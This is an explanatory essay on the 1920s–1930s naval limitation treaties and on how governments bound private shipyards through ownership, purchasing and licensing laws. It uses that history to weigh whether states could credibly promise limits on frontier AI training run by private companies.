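# State-Owned Warships and Private AI Developers: What Governments Must Control Before They Can Promise Restraint

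## What does a government need before it can promise restraint?

Between 1922 and 1936 the world's leading naval powers (the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy) limited their fleets by treaty. They scrapped battleships, stopped work on others and accepted ceilings on what they could build later. Some researchers now want governments to make similar promises about artificial intelligence (AI), for example that nobody will train a system above a given size. Sceptics reply that governments ordered and paid for their own warships, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. How much that difference matters depends on what a government has to control before it can make a credible promise.

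### The naval treaties

At the opening of the Washington conference in November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the three largest navies scrap many of their capital ships, including ships still under construction. According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (2012), a short history on the blog Arms Control Wonk, Hughes knew that Congress would not support a vigorous naval buildup anyway. Under the final agreement, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

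The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force in August 1923. The American diplomatic papers carry its text as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The treaty defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun above 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or mount guns above 16 inches, and with a few listed exceptions no power could lay one down for ten years. Each power also accepted a quota for its total capital-ship tonnage, which was a ceiling it had no duty to build up to. Strictly, the quota governed replacement tonnage, so Britain began with 580,450 tons of retained ships and was to come down to 525,000 as new ships replaced old ones.

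The powers capped the size of each smaller warship but not the number, and the competition moved into heavy cruisers and submarines. In the London treaty of 1930 (the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), the United States, Britain and Japan accepted overall limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. All five agreed not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 through 1936, except for some that France and Italy already had a right to build.

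The main ceilings, in tons, were these:

| Class and treaty | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no total | no total |
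| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no total | no total |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no total | no total |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no total | no total |

Japan had come to resent the 5-5-3 ratio in the first row. Its ambassador in Washington handed over a notice of termination with a covering note. The note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that Tokyo wanted the ratio system gone and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly. None agreed. The official record, UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922), dates the denunciation to 29 December 1934 and its effect to 31 December 1936, because a power had to give two years' notice to leave. Notice from one power ended the treaty for all of them. The American secretary of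 state accepted that Japan was within its rights. *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (Hull, 1934) said that any nation could decline to renew a treaty and that the limits stayed in force for the two years.

A second London treaty, signed in March 1936, kept limits on individual ships but dropped the national totals. Capital ships were still limited to 35,000 tons. Their guns were limited to 14 inches, or 16 if any of the Washington powers did not accept the lower limit. Davis (1936), who chaired the American delegation, told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that two of those powers, Italy and Japan, had not signed, and that Japan had left the conference after the others refused to replace the ratio with equal fleets.

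Critics of AI agreements cite this ending. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns in *AI Dialogue with China* that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction while its former partners were stuck with fleets they had planned around the treaty. That account omits the two years in which the limits still bound Japan. Japan's government also no longer wanted to keep its promise. It left openly, under a clause that all five powers had agreed to, and no shipbuilder forced it to leave. Who owns or pays for a technology has little to do with that kind of failure. It matters mainly when a government wants to keep its promise and can't, which is the concern with private industry.

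### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model's weights are the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer sets them by gathering a huge amount of data and running an automated process on thousands of specialised chips. The process adjusts the weights bit by bit until the model performs well. Further rounds of training then fit the model to particular tasks. The processing power this takes is called compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, estimate the compute for two models in *An International Agreement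 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both were somewhat behind the best models of 2025.

The developer then runs the finished model in data centres and sells access to it. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model too.

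### Promises about oneself and promises about others

A treaty binds states, so when a shipyard or software company does something the treaty forbids, only a state can be in breach. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its control. It is not automatically responsible for what its citizens and companies do, but it can be at fault for failing to take measures that it owed to other states. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice similarly stopped short of creating direct obligations for businesses but affirmed that states have a duty to regulate them, according to Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025).

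A promise about private activity is only as reliable as the state's power over the people who carry out that activity. Even if ministers sign in good faith and the legislature ratifies, the promise can fail because no official has the authority to stop a company. On this understanding, a binding commitment needs both legal force between the states and the domestic power in each state to carry it out. A government without that power needs an implementing law, a domestic statute that supplies it.

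How much power a government needs depends on the kind of promise it makes. An obligation on the state's own conduct covers only what the government itself does. In Article III of the Washington treaty, the five powers agreed to abandon their capital-ship programmes and to build or acquire no new capital ships except replacements. A government keeps that promise by not ordering the ships. An obligation over a jurisdiction is a promise that nobody, public or private, will do a certain thing on territory the state governs. Article V goes this far, ruling out any capital ship above 35,000 tons "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party. If a private British yard had built a 40,000-ton battleship for a foreign navy, Britain would have been in breach even though it had not ordered or paid for the ship.

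Article 7 of the 1930 London treaty dealt separately with submarines a government obtained for itself and submarines built within its jurisdiction. No party could acquire or build a submarine above 2,000 tons, or have one built for it, though each was allowed three larger boats. A later paragraph extended the ban to all construction within a party's jurisdiction, but only once the treaty was in force for every signatory. The reason for the delay was probably commercial, since a country that closed its yards to foreign customers early would have lost those orders to yards in a country that had not yet ratified.

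No treaty of this sort exists for AI, but Scher and colleagues have drafted one. A single sentence of its Article IV contains both obligations: each party would agree not to conduct training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. The first obligation would cover state bodies, such as a defence ministry with its own data centre, and the second would cover companies. A government that accepted only the first would give up very little, since companies do nearly all the training at that scale.

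### Four means of control

A government can control a technology as its buyer, owner, or licensing authority, or through the inputs its makers depend on.

Buying is the least demanding form of control. A government that is the only buyer, or monopsonist, can stop production by not ordering, without inspectors or criminal penalties. It loses some of that power as soon as the producer has other customers. Shipyards could also sell to foreign navies, and AI companies can sell to almost anyone who can pay.

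An owner can give orders to managers whoever the customer is. Private companies owned many of the shipyards that built warships, but each government owned its finished fleet, so it could scrap its ships. The Washington treaty gave the powers six months to make most of the surplus ships unfit for combat, by removing the guns and ammunition among other things, and eighteen months to finish the scrapping. The closest equivalent in AI would be to delete a model's weights, which belong to the company. A government could gain an owner's powers over them through nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or industry to the state.

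A government can license an activity without funding or owning it. It needs a statute that bans the activity without a permit, staff who can find out what companies are doing, and penalties that a rich company will take seriously. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would ban anything larger. The inspectors would have access to the training code and data beforehand. Licensing is weaker against a company that can do the same work abroad, because it only works on people and premises within the state's reach.

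A government can also control the inputs that makers cannot do without. For AI, the obvious one is the chip. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher pointed out that Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates many of them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes key machines used to fabricate them. Scher speculated that about three factories produce all the central components. The draft treaty would accordingly ban clusters of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States that control chip exports could also use them as leverage over other governments. One scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would deny advanced chips to any country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI.

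Chip controls are imprecise, though, because the same chips train new models and run old ones. Scher concedes that methods for telling from outside which is happening are at an early stage. Control over chip production is also concentrated in a few places. A country that imports all its chips can count those that arrive, but it has no say over the factories that make them.

A government can often promise restraint in its own conduct using only its power as a buyer, but it needs more than that to promise restraint by everyone in its jurisdiction, unless it is the only customer.

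### The case that AI is different

Writers on AI mostly draw the contrast with nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that governments led the development of nuclear technology, while private companies drive AI and are far ahead of any comparable government effort. Scher favours a treaty but counts this as a key difference between the two technologies. BlueDot Impact's course reader, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, makes the stronger claim that the private sector will probably push AI forward whatever governments do. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the frontier laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states can design rules.

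For navies, the argument is a good one, though it has to rest more on governments buying the warships than on owning them. Battleships had no civilian use, and no investor would have financed one on the chance of a sale, so every capital ship in the five fleets depended on a government's order and on public money. When the five powers promised to stop building, each could keep its promise by placing no more orders. The others had reason to believe it because the government making the promise also controlled the money. AI developers have investors and other paying customers, so they would stay in business even if a government cancelled all its AI contracts. To promise restraint, a government would have to answer for firms that it neither owns nor keeps in business, perhaps under laws that its legislature has yet to pass, and a rival would be right to discount that promise. If all of this holds,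 the naval treaties offer little guidance for AI.

The R Street Institute raises a separate objection, arguing that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it. If so, public ownership would not solve the problem, because foreigners would find a state laboratory just as hard to check. FLOP ceilings are meant to supply the missing unit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this unit is imperfect, because better algorithms let the same compute train more capable models over time. Their draft therefore restricts research as well.

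The argument from purchase has weak spots on both the AI and naval sides. A government that buys nothing from AI companies may still license them or control their chips. And if withholding orders had been enough to limit warships, the negotiators of 1922 would hardly have needed the wording about jurisdiction in Article V, or Article XVI, which required each power to report warship contracts between builders on its territory and navies outside the treaty. Many warships of the period came from private yards, some of which also sold abroad, and Britain had to pass a new law before it could stop its own yards from breaking the treaty.

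## Who owned the shipyards, and who could stop the ships?

A warship of the 1920s could be called state-owned because a government owned the finished ship, paid for it, or owned the yard that built it. The five powers that signed the Washington treaty owned and paid for their fleets, but they did not own all the yards. Private companies held the orders for more than half of the capital ships that the treaty stopped.

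A government can scrap a ship it owns and stop work on one it is paying for. Owning the yard as well adds less than one might expect, because although the navy can give orders to the yard's managers and has no builder to compensate, the yard still buys materials from private firms. In 1922 Congress voted money towards the bills of subcontractors on the suspended American ships. The Navy Department asked for "subcontractors" to include firms that supplied its own yards directly. This request is listed as *War-ships. Subcontractors* in the Monthly Catalog, the federal government's list of its publications.

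### The yards behind the cancelled ships

*Scrapping to Start* (1923), an article in New Zealand's *Evening Post* that July, carried a cable from Washington that counted seven battleships and four battlecruisers due to be dismantled while still under construction. (A battlecruiser was a capital ship that gave up some armour for speed.) Two more American battlecruisers became aircraft carriers, making thirteen ships in all. The US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command places four of the battleships in government navy yards and a fifth, the *Iowa*, at Newport News, a private yard. The table adds the other American ships, the four battlecruisers Britain had on order and four large Japanese ships.

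| Country | Yard | Owner | Ships | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | New York Navy Yard | State | *South Dakota*, *Indiana* | Scrap |
| United States | Mare Island Navy Yard | State | *Montana* | Scrap |
| United States | Norfolk Navy Yard | State | *North Carolina* | Scrap |
| United States | Philadelphia Navy Yard | State | *Constitution*, *United States* | Scrap |
| United States | Newport News Shipbuilding | Private | *Iowa*, *Constellation*, *Ranger* | Scrap |
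| United States | Fore River | Private | *Massachusetts*, *Lexington* | Scrap; aircraft carrier |
| United States | New York Shipbuilding | Private | *Washington*, *Saratoga* | Target ship; aircraft carrier |
| Britain | John Brown, Fairfield, Beardmore, Swan Hunter | Private | Four unnamed battlecruisers, one at each yard | Never laid down |
| Japan | Mitsubishi, Nagasaki | Private | *Tosa* | Target ship |
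| Japan | Kawasaki, Kobe | Private | *Kaga* | Aircraft carrier |
| Japan | Yokosuka Naval Arsenal | State | *Amagi* | Scrap, after earthquake damage |
| Japan | Kure Naval Arsenal | State | *Akagi* | Aircraft carrier |

Private yards had 13 of these 21 ships, or 62 per cent: seven of the thirteen American ships, all four of the British and two of the four Japanese. They also have the majority under two other ways of counting. Britain never laid a keel for its four ships, and without them the private share is 9 of 17. Japan also gave up the *Atago* and *Takao*, sister ships of the *Amagi* that Kawasaki and Mitsubishi had barely started, and adding them to the original 21 makes the private share 15 of 23.

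### How the buyer stopped them

If private ownership of a yard made a ship harder to stop, the histories of two battleships of the same class being built in Virginia should differ. The *Iowa* was at the private yard in Newport News, and the *North Carolina* was across Hampton Roads in the government's Norfolk Navy Yard. According to the NAVSEA Shipbuilding Support Office, which keeps records on US Navy ships, work on the *Iowa* stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the powers signed the treaty, with the ship 31.8 per cent complete. The Navy cancelled it on 17 August 1923 and sold it for scrap on 8 November. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS North Carolina (BB-52), 1919 Program* gives nearly the same history for the *North Carolina*, which was suspended in February 1922, then cancelled, then sold in October or November 1923. Breakers took both hulls apart on the slipways.

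Newport News could not hold out. The cost limit for a ship of this class was $21 million, and about two thirds of the work on the *Iowa* remained, so finishing it might have cost the company something like $14 million of its own money. The US Navy no longer wanted the ship, and the other four large navies had just promised not to acquire one like it. A sole buyer is in a strong position even when the builder owns the slipway and cranes and has the skills, because the builder has no reason to use them on a battleship that nobody will pay for.

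Governments stopped the ships in stages, beginning with a suspension of work. Britain suspended its contracts before there was a treaty to sign, as Leo Amery, the junior minister at the Admiralty, told the House of Commons on 19 December 1921 (Hansard, the official record of Parliament). Because a suspension can be reversed, each government could stop work at once without relying on the others to ratify the treaty. In February 1922 the Admiralty said, also in Hansard, that it would lay down none of the four battlecruisers unless a signatory failed to ratify, in which case it would have to reconsider.

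Ratification took eighteen months, and the delay tied up shipyard space. The *Iowa* occupied a slipway at Newport News for 21 months after work stopped, so the yard could build nothing else there. Japan held its capital ships in suspension over the same period, according to *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps*, an American press report on the exchange of ratifications.

The Navy then cancelled the *Iowa* on 17 August 1923. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* gives the same date for the deposit of ratifications. According to the press report, officials had arranged for a telephone call to the Navy Department the moment the last delegate signed, and scrapping orders went out by wire almost immediately.

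The officials who sent those orders had legal authority from Congress, which had passed an act on 1 July 1922 authorising the President to scrap vessels under the treaty. The President then delegated part of that authority to the secretary of the Navy in an order that the Monthly Catalog lists as *War-ships. Executive order*. When Congress authorised new cruisers in 1929, it also empowered the President to suspend construction, in whole or in part, if the United States joined a further naval agreement. Where a legislature has ordered ships by law, the executive may need its permission to stop them. That permission is easier to get than a power to regulate private industry, because it covers only the government's own conduct.

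### What the builders received

A buyer who cancels a ship has to settle with the builder. The fullest figures on these settlements are British, because members of Parliament kept asking for them. The Admiralty had ordered the four battlecruisers in October 1921, a month before the conference opened. According to Hansard, on 16 December one member asked about compensation for shipbuilders who stood to lose money and workmen who would lose wages. Another wanted to spend the money on some other scheme to relieve unemployment in the shipbuilding districts. Amery answered that discussing the contracts would not be in the public interest.

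By 8 March 1922 he could report that the Admiralty had paid contractors £533,279. According to Hansard, he explained that all but about £25,000 of this was for gun mountings. Britain needed mountings of the same type, though fewer of them, for the two smaller battleships the treaty allowed it to build. By 10 April the total in Hansard had reached £935,218, all but about £60,000 of it for material the two new ships would need anyway. On those figures, Britain had wasted only around 6 per cent of its spending so far, but they exclude the final settlement with the builders, which the Admiralty was still negotiating.

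Makers of guns, mountings and armour could reuse part of their work in the replacement battleships. But the four yards that had lost battlecruiser orders received none of the new ones, which the Admiralty gave to Armstrong Whitworth and Cammell Laird in December 1922.

Some contractors did recover lost profits. Later that December another Admiralty minister, Bolton Eyres-Monsell, told the Commons that in "a few isolated cases" the Admiralty had compensated warship builders for lost profits and overheads on broken contracts. According to Hansard, he said it paid only after close examination proved that the money was legally due. He would not publish the amounts and did not say whether the battlecruiser builders were among the recipients, so his answer does not show what the treaty cost.

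The available figure for the United States is the $5 million that Congress appropriated for the suspended ships in the Third Deficiency Act (U.S. Congress, 1922). The money was to cover the ships' care and preservation, the handling and listing of materials, and payments "toward" subcontractors' bills for material they had already finished. It therefore did not fully settle with the subcontractors or compensate the main shipbuilders for the profits they had expected.

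American courts had meanwhile been working out what a supplier could claim when the government cancelled a contract. The best-documented example is *De Laval Steam Turbine Co. v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1931, although it concerns neither the treaty nor the Navy. De Laval had contracts to make ship turbines for private firms. In 1918 the government's Emergency Fleet Corporation requisitioned the contracts, which put the government in the buyers' place. After the Armistice, the Corporation stopped work on three of them, worth $1,101,000 in all.

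The lower court allowed De Laval its unreimbursed costs of $116,232, plus $30,000 for stopping work and $15,000 for storage. After deductions, including money the Fleet Corporation had already paid, the company was due $84,074. The court added $8,500 as the value of the three contracts on the day the government cancelled them. De Laval also wanted the profit of more than $300,000 that it would have made by completing the work.

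According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report of the case, the company argued that the government had taken valuable rights from it at the moment of requisition. It said that assured profits gave those rights their value, and that a later cancellation could not reduce the debt. The Court disagreed. A government that cancels a contract under a lawful power to take property owes just compensation, meaning what the contract was worth when it ended, rather than the damages owed for an unlawful breach, which can include lost profits. The prospect of profit could influence the contract's value, but the owner could not claim the profit itself. The Court relied on its earlier decision in *Russell Motor Car Co. v. United States* (1923), which did involve a naval supplier. As the Court recounted in *De Laval*, the secretary of the Navy had cancelled a contract for war supplies after the Armistice,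 and the manufacturer had sued.

A builder who lost a battlecruiser to the Washington treaty may have had a stronger claim to its expected profits. Both decisions rested on a wartime law of 1917 that let the President cancel "any existing or future contract". Without a comparable power, a cancellation in peacetime could count as a breach, and the builder could then claim its profits unless the contract ruled them out. The price of restraint can therefore depend heavily on domestic law, because a statutory right to cancel can limit what a government owes to the cost of the work done.

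None of these figures covers the Japanese builders. When the American navy converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* to aircraft carriers, it left them with the private yards that had begun them. Japan also converted the *Kaga*, but towed it from Kawasaki's yard to the naval arsenal at Yokosuka, where the state took over the rest of the work.

### What the scrap was worth

TIME reported in early 1925 that the US Navy had scrapped and sold 24 ships that had cost $197,418,620, and that the government had received $2,257,474 for the metal. That is 1.14 per cent of the cost, or about $94,000 a ship. In 1922 Congress had set aside $5 million for the suspended ships and their subcontractors, more than twice what the scrap brought in.

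The percentage covers 24 ships, only 10 of which were unfinished, so it does not measure the loss from stopping construction. The other 14 had already served in the fleet, and some, such as the *Maine* and *Missouri*, were about twenty years old and of little military use. The Navy would soon have had to scrap those even without a treaty. The list also leaves out the *Washington*, which earned nothing because the Navy sank it in target practice.

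Broken-up battleships sold for little, so a government that kept its promise to scrap one could not recover its money and would need years to replace the ship. The American government could accept that loss because it owned the ships, whereas a private owner would have expected payment for a ship's value before agreeing to scrap it.

### What buying power could not do

As the sole buyer, each government could easily stop its programme, but this power gave it no reason to do so, and governments had used the same power to order the ships. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) ranks money first among their reasons for changing course. France and Italy had war damage to repair, Japan had chronic economic difficulties, and an American recession had made military spending unpopular with voters. A government with motives like these can stop without a treaty. At the Armistice,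 Britain had contracts for three sister ships of the battlecruiser *Hood*, and work had begun on all three. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1921) records a member asking, months before the conference met, what the government had paid the contractors for cancelling them.

The battleship *Mutsu* is the clearest case of a government that could have stopped a ship but did not want to. Japan's navy had ordered the ship, paid for it and built it in its own arsenal at Yokosuka. Hughes wanted it scrapped, and Japan refused. Navy General Board, a naval history website that follows the negotiations through the delegates' records, reports that Hughes told the other two delegations on 12 December 1921 that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build in response. Japan kept its ship, the United States finished the *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, and Britain won the right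 to two new battleships. The American ships were in private yards and the *Mutsu* was in a state yard, but this difference in ownership did not affect which ships survived.

Navy General Board also argues that Britain never meant to finish its four battlecruisers. On this account, the government ordered them just before the conference to have something to trade away, and the Treasury never intended to pay for them. If so, Britain gave up little in its largest gesture of restraint, and a sole buyer can order ships as bargaining chips as easily as it can cancel them. The parliamentary record fits this only in part. Members spoke of sums the House had voted for the ships, and the July 1922 answer in Hansard confirms that the Admiralty had ordered guns, mountings and armour for all four. Those orders led to payments, so the programme had moved beyond planning, though the government may have doubted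 that it would finish the ships.

A government could not stop a warship that somebody else had ordered just by controlling its own orders. Britain agreed to scrap four older battleships, including the *Erin*, to get its two new ones. Vickers, a private firm, had built the *Erin* in Britain for the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans had ordered and paid for the ship, so the Admiralty had no order to withhold. Britain seized it in 1914, as the First World War began. Seizure was hardly a practical policy in peacetime, when British yards depended partly on foreign orders. Britain needed the licensing law that Parliament passed in 1922 to control those orders.

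## How did treaties bind private yards, including those building for foreign navies?

The Washington treaty, which Britain signed in February 1922, covered private yards as well as the government's own orders. On 7 July, Leo Amery of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that the government had no power to stop a private citizen or firm from building any ship they liked. According to Hansard, he said the Admiralty could keep its own fleet within the limits by administrative action, but needed a new law to control a yard with a foreign customer.

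Existing law gave ministers little authority over private yards. The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870 barred British yards from building or arming ships for either side in a war between two foreign powers, but it did not cover peacetime orders.

### What the treaty required

Seven articles in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* concern private builders or ships for foreign navies. A government could obey two of them by restricting only its own actions, but its compliance with the other five depended on its power over shipbuilders.

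| Article | Rule | Could a government comply without power over private yards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | Nobody may build a capital ship above 35,000 tons within a party's jurisdiction | No |
| IX | Nobody may build an aircraft carrier above 27,000 tons there, though each party may build two of up to 33,000 tons | No |
| XI | Nobody may build any other warship above 10,000 tons there | No |
| XV | A warship for a country outside the treaty must keep to the treaty's limits on size and guns for its type | No |
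| XVI | A government must tell the other parties when a yard signs a contract for such a ship and lays the keel, and must give the ship's particulars | Only if it could find out about private contracts |
| XVII | A party at war may not use as a warship any vessel that its yards are building for another country, or have built and not delivered | Yes |
| XVIII | A party may not give, sell or transfer a warship so that it can join a foreign navy | Yes |

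Article V limited the displacement of capital ships built for export, but not their guns. The bans on guns above 16 inches for capital ships and 8 inches for smaller warships applied only to the five powers' own vessels, so Article XV extended them to ships built for other navies. A yard on the Tyne could therefore sell Brazil a battleship of up to 35,000 tons with guns of up to 16 inches. The treaty did not limit how many such ships the yard could sell. Its quotas covered only the five powers' fleets, so a Brazilian battleship would not have counted against Britain's quota.

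In 1914, Britain seized a battleship built for the Ottoman navy and used it in its own fleet as *Erin*. Under Article XVII, a government could still seize a foreign customer's ship, but it could no longer fight with it. The rule may have suited the yards, since foreign navies had less reason to fear losing the ships they ordered.

Article XVIII applied to ships the governments already owned. In the July debate, Major Lowther, a Conservative member who followed South American affairs, complained that the article would hurt the smaller Latin American republics, which bought nearly obsolete warships because they could not afford new ones. He expected them to turn to Germany and Spain. The article did not stop private yards from selling new ships abroad, and Articles XV and XVI would have had no purpose if it had.

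### The British licence

Parliament bound private yards through the Treaties of Washington Act 1922. The Act's first clause, which Hansard prints in full, required an Admiralty licence to build a warship, to convert or arm another ship to serve as one, or to deliver either to a customer. If a builder claimed that a vessel was not a warship, the Admiralty made the final decision.

Applicants had to give the Admiralty whatever designs and particulars it asked for. Officials with a warrant could enter any shipyard, make inquiries and search the ship. Colonel Wedgwood, an MP and former warship designer, said that ten or fifteen years earlier the big armament firms would have blocked such a bill, accusing the Admiralty of passing one firm's secrets to another. In 1922 they accepted it without resistance, perhaps because they were short of work and the Admiralty was still their best customer.

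An offender faced a fine of up to £100, up to two years in prison with or without hard labour, and the loss of the ship. Directors and managers were personally liable if they knew about the offence. Lord Lee of Fareham, the First Lord (the minister in charge of the Admiralty), had taken the bill through the House of Lords in June. According to Hansard, he conceded there that the fine might not be very effective and expected forfeiture to matter most. The figures support his view. One member in the Commons debate supposed that a battleship might cost £7 million, 70,000 times the maximum fine. A yard that forfeited a half-built ship would lose most of what it had spent and also face an angry customer.

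Lee did not plan to hire anyone to run the system. He said the Admiralty's construction staff could handle the work because applications would be "very rare".

Under the Act, the Admiralty could refuse a licence or attach conditions to it only where that was necessary to keep Britain's treaty obligations. Lee presented this limit as a protection against arbitrary officials, since the bill restricted the liberty of the subject. It also meant the Admiralty could not use the Act to refuse a 35,000-ton battleship to a country whose policy it disliked.

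The Act did not cover guns or armour. Lieutenant-Commander Kenworthy proposed an amendment requiring a licence to make equipment suitable only for warships, arguing that it was no use controlling ships while firms could make unlimited shells and torpedoes. The chairman ruled the amendment out of order because the treaty said nothing about equipment. A British firm could therefore sell gun mountings for a ship being built elsewhere without a licence under the Act. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty avoids a similar gap by restricting both training runs and the chips used for them.

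The Act also could not bind yards in countries outside the treaty, such as Spain. One member warned that German engineers might set up in business there. Amery replied that a capital ship takes so long to build that the treaty powers would have time to protest, and that the treaty provided for a new conference in such a case.

Members also asked how governments would check each other's compliance. Cecil L'Estrange Malone asked how Britain could be sure that Japan was really dismantling its battleships. Amery answered that each power would let the others' naval attachés inspect work in private dockyards and elsewhere, and that the powers would otherwise "trust each other's honour". Wedgwood wanted international inspectors and said he would not mind if they were French or German, but the Act did not create any. It let the British government find out what its own yards were doing, while foreign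 governments still depended on British reports and what their attachés could see.

A further clause, recorded in Hansard, would let the government set the Act's start date by Order in Council, so Britain could have its powers ready while it waited for other countries to ratify the treaty.

### Did other countries pass similar laws?

Britain's dominions made their own laws. Australia's *Treaties of Washington Act 1922*, which had the same title as the British act, dates from 30 August of that year, according to the Federal Register of Legislation. India's followed in March 1923. *The Indian Naval Armament Act, 1923*, as reproduced in the online legal database CaseMine, has the same licence, the same narrow ground for refusing one and the same maximum prison term as the British act. It is harder on company directors, who were guilty unless they could prove that the offence took place without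 their knowledge and consent.

It is harder to establish how the other four signatories bound their private yards. In June 1922 Lee told the Lords that the French and Italian parliaments were considering bills to ratify the treaty, and that Japan needed no legislation or parliamentary approval. But a parliament can approve a treaty without giving officials any new power over shipbuilders. It is unclear whether France, Italy or Japan ever created a licence like the British one, or whether their governments already had enough authority without one.

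Both ministers thought that the United States needed some "minor enabling legislation". When a member asked Amery whether Congress had passed a bill like Britain's, he said he did not think so. Congress probably never did. The State Department's *Index* to its published papers on relations with the Soviet Union lists the laws that bore on Soviet attempts to buy warships in the 1930s: the Espionage Act of 1917, the Neutrality Acts of 1935 and 1937, and the regulations on the arms trade. If Congress had passed a law to carry out the naval treaties, it should be on that list.

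The Neutrality Act of 1935 came closest to binding private yards. It required a licence for every export of arms, including warships, and officials could not issue one if the export would violate a treaty. The United States could therefore legally block the sale of an oversized battleship abroad, but the Act came thirteen years after the Washington treaty and did not cover construction. A yard could have broken Article V as soon as the hull passed 35,000 tons, long before it needed an export licence.

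### The export trade

The British licence was little used in its first years. On 11 July 1923 a member asked Amery how many war vessels private yards in Britain were building for foreign powers. According to Hansard, Amery answered that there was one, a coastal motor boat for Siam. He added that no treaty prohibited such work, though the Washington treaty set limits on tonnage and armament.

Orders picked up later in the decade. Thornycroft built six destroyers for Chile in the late 1920s, and Yarrow launched a large destroyer, the *Dubrovnik*, for Yugoslavia in 1931. J. Samuel White's yard on the Isle of Wight built two more destroyers for Poland. Vickers-Armstrongs launched a 6,500-ton cruiser for Argentina in 1937. British yards also had competitors in other treaty countries. Italian builders had already sold Argentina two cruisers of about 6,800 tons, and Kawasaki in Japan built two small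 coastal defence ships for Siam.

All of these ships were well below the Washington limit of 10,000 tons for cruisers and smaller warships. No foreign navy received a new battleship from a yard in any of the five countries between 1922 and 1939. The treaty probably had little to do with this, because most customers could not have afforded a ship anywhere near the limit, so the Admiralty had little occasion to refuse one.

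### How the later treaties changed the rules

The London treaty of 1930 extended the jurisdiction rule to small aircraft carriers and submarines. Its new tonnage limits covered only the signatories' own fleets, so a yard could still build any number of destroyers for foreign customers.

The second London treaty, of March 1936, applied the same rule to every class of ship it limited. No party could build a vessel above the limits, have one built for it, or allow one to be built within its jurisdiction. The treaty also tightened the limits, lowering the maximum for an aircraft carrier from 27,000 to 23,000 tons and restricting new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. Because it dropped the limits on each nation's total tonnage, its restrictions on a private yard's exports were now much the same as those on the government's own orders.

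Each new treaty could leave the domestic law out of date, because officials could refuse a licence only to enforce the treaty that the law named. India had to amend its Act in 1937 to name the 1936 treaty instead of the Washington treaty. The amendment also required builders who already had a licence to hand over designs on demand. Without this requirement, a yard that had started a ship under the old rules could have withheld details that the government now had to give other countries.

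### The Soviet order for an American battleship

The hardest test of these rules came in the United States. According to Maddux's *United States-Soviet Naval Relations in the 1930's* (1976), the Soviet Union repeatedly tried to buy American warships from 1936. It worked through the Carp Export and Import Corporation, a purchasing agency under Sam Carp. At first Carp wanted to buy guns, armour and other material for one or more battleships to be assembled in the Soviet Union. By August 1937, according to a New York Times story in the Evening Star's *Battleship Construction* (1937), a Soviet commission was negotiating for a complete 35,000-ton ship with nine 16-inch guns. Three similar ships were to follow, at a cost of $100 million to $200 million.

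The Bethlehem Shipbuilding Corporation was the obvious builder, but it would not sign. That summer Carp's lawyer, a former congressman named Scott Ferris, went to the State Department to ask how to overcome the government's objections. Joseph Green, who ran the office in charge of arms exports, told him the government had none. According to Green's *Memorandum by the Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control*, the deal was stuck because Bethlehem seemed unwilling to take the contract.

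In late August, Admiral William Leahy, then acting secretary of the Navy, told Green that Bethlehem could not produce the plans or materials without constant help from the Navy. Leahy doubted that the company could make armour of the right quality, and he believed that only the Navy's own arsenals could manufacture 16-inch guns. Although the government had no objection to the sale, Leahy said the Navy would not give such help, because active and prolonged cooperation in building a foreign battleship was "definitely contrary to the policy of the Government".

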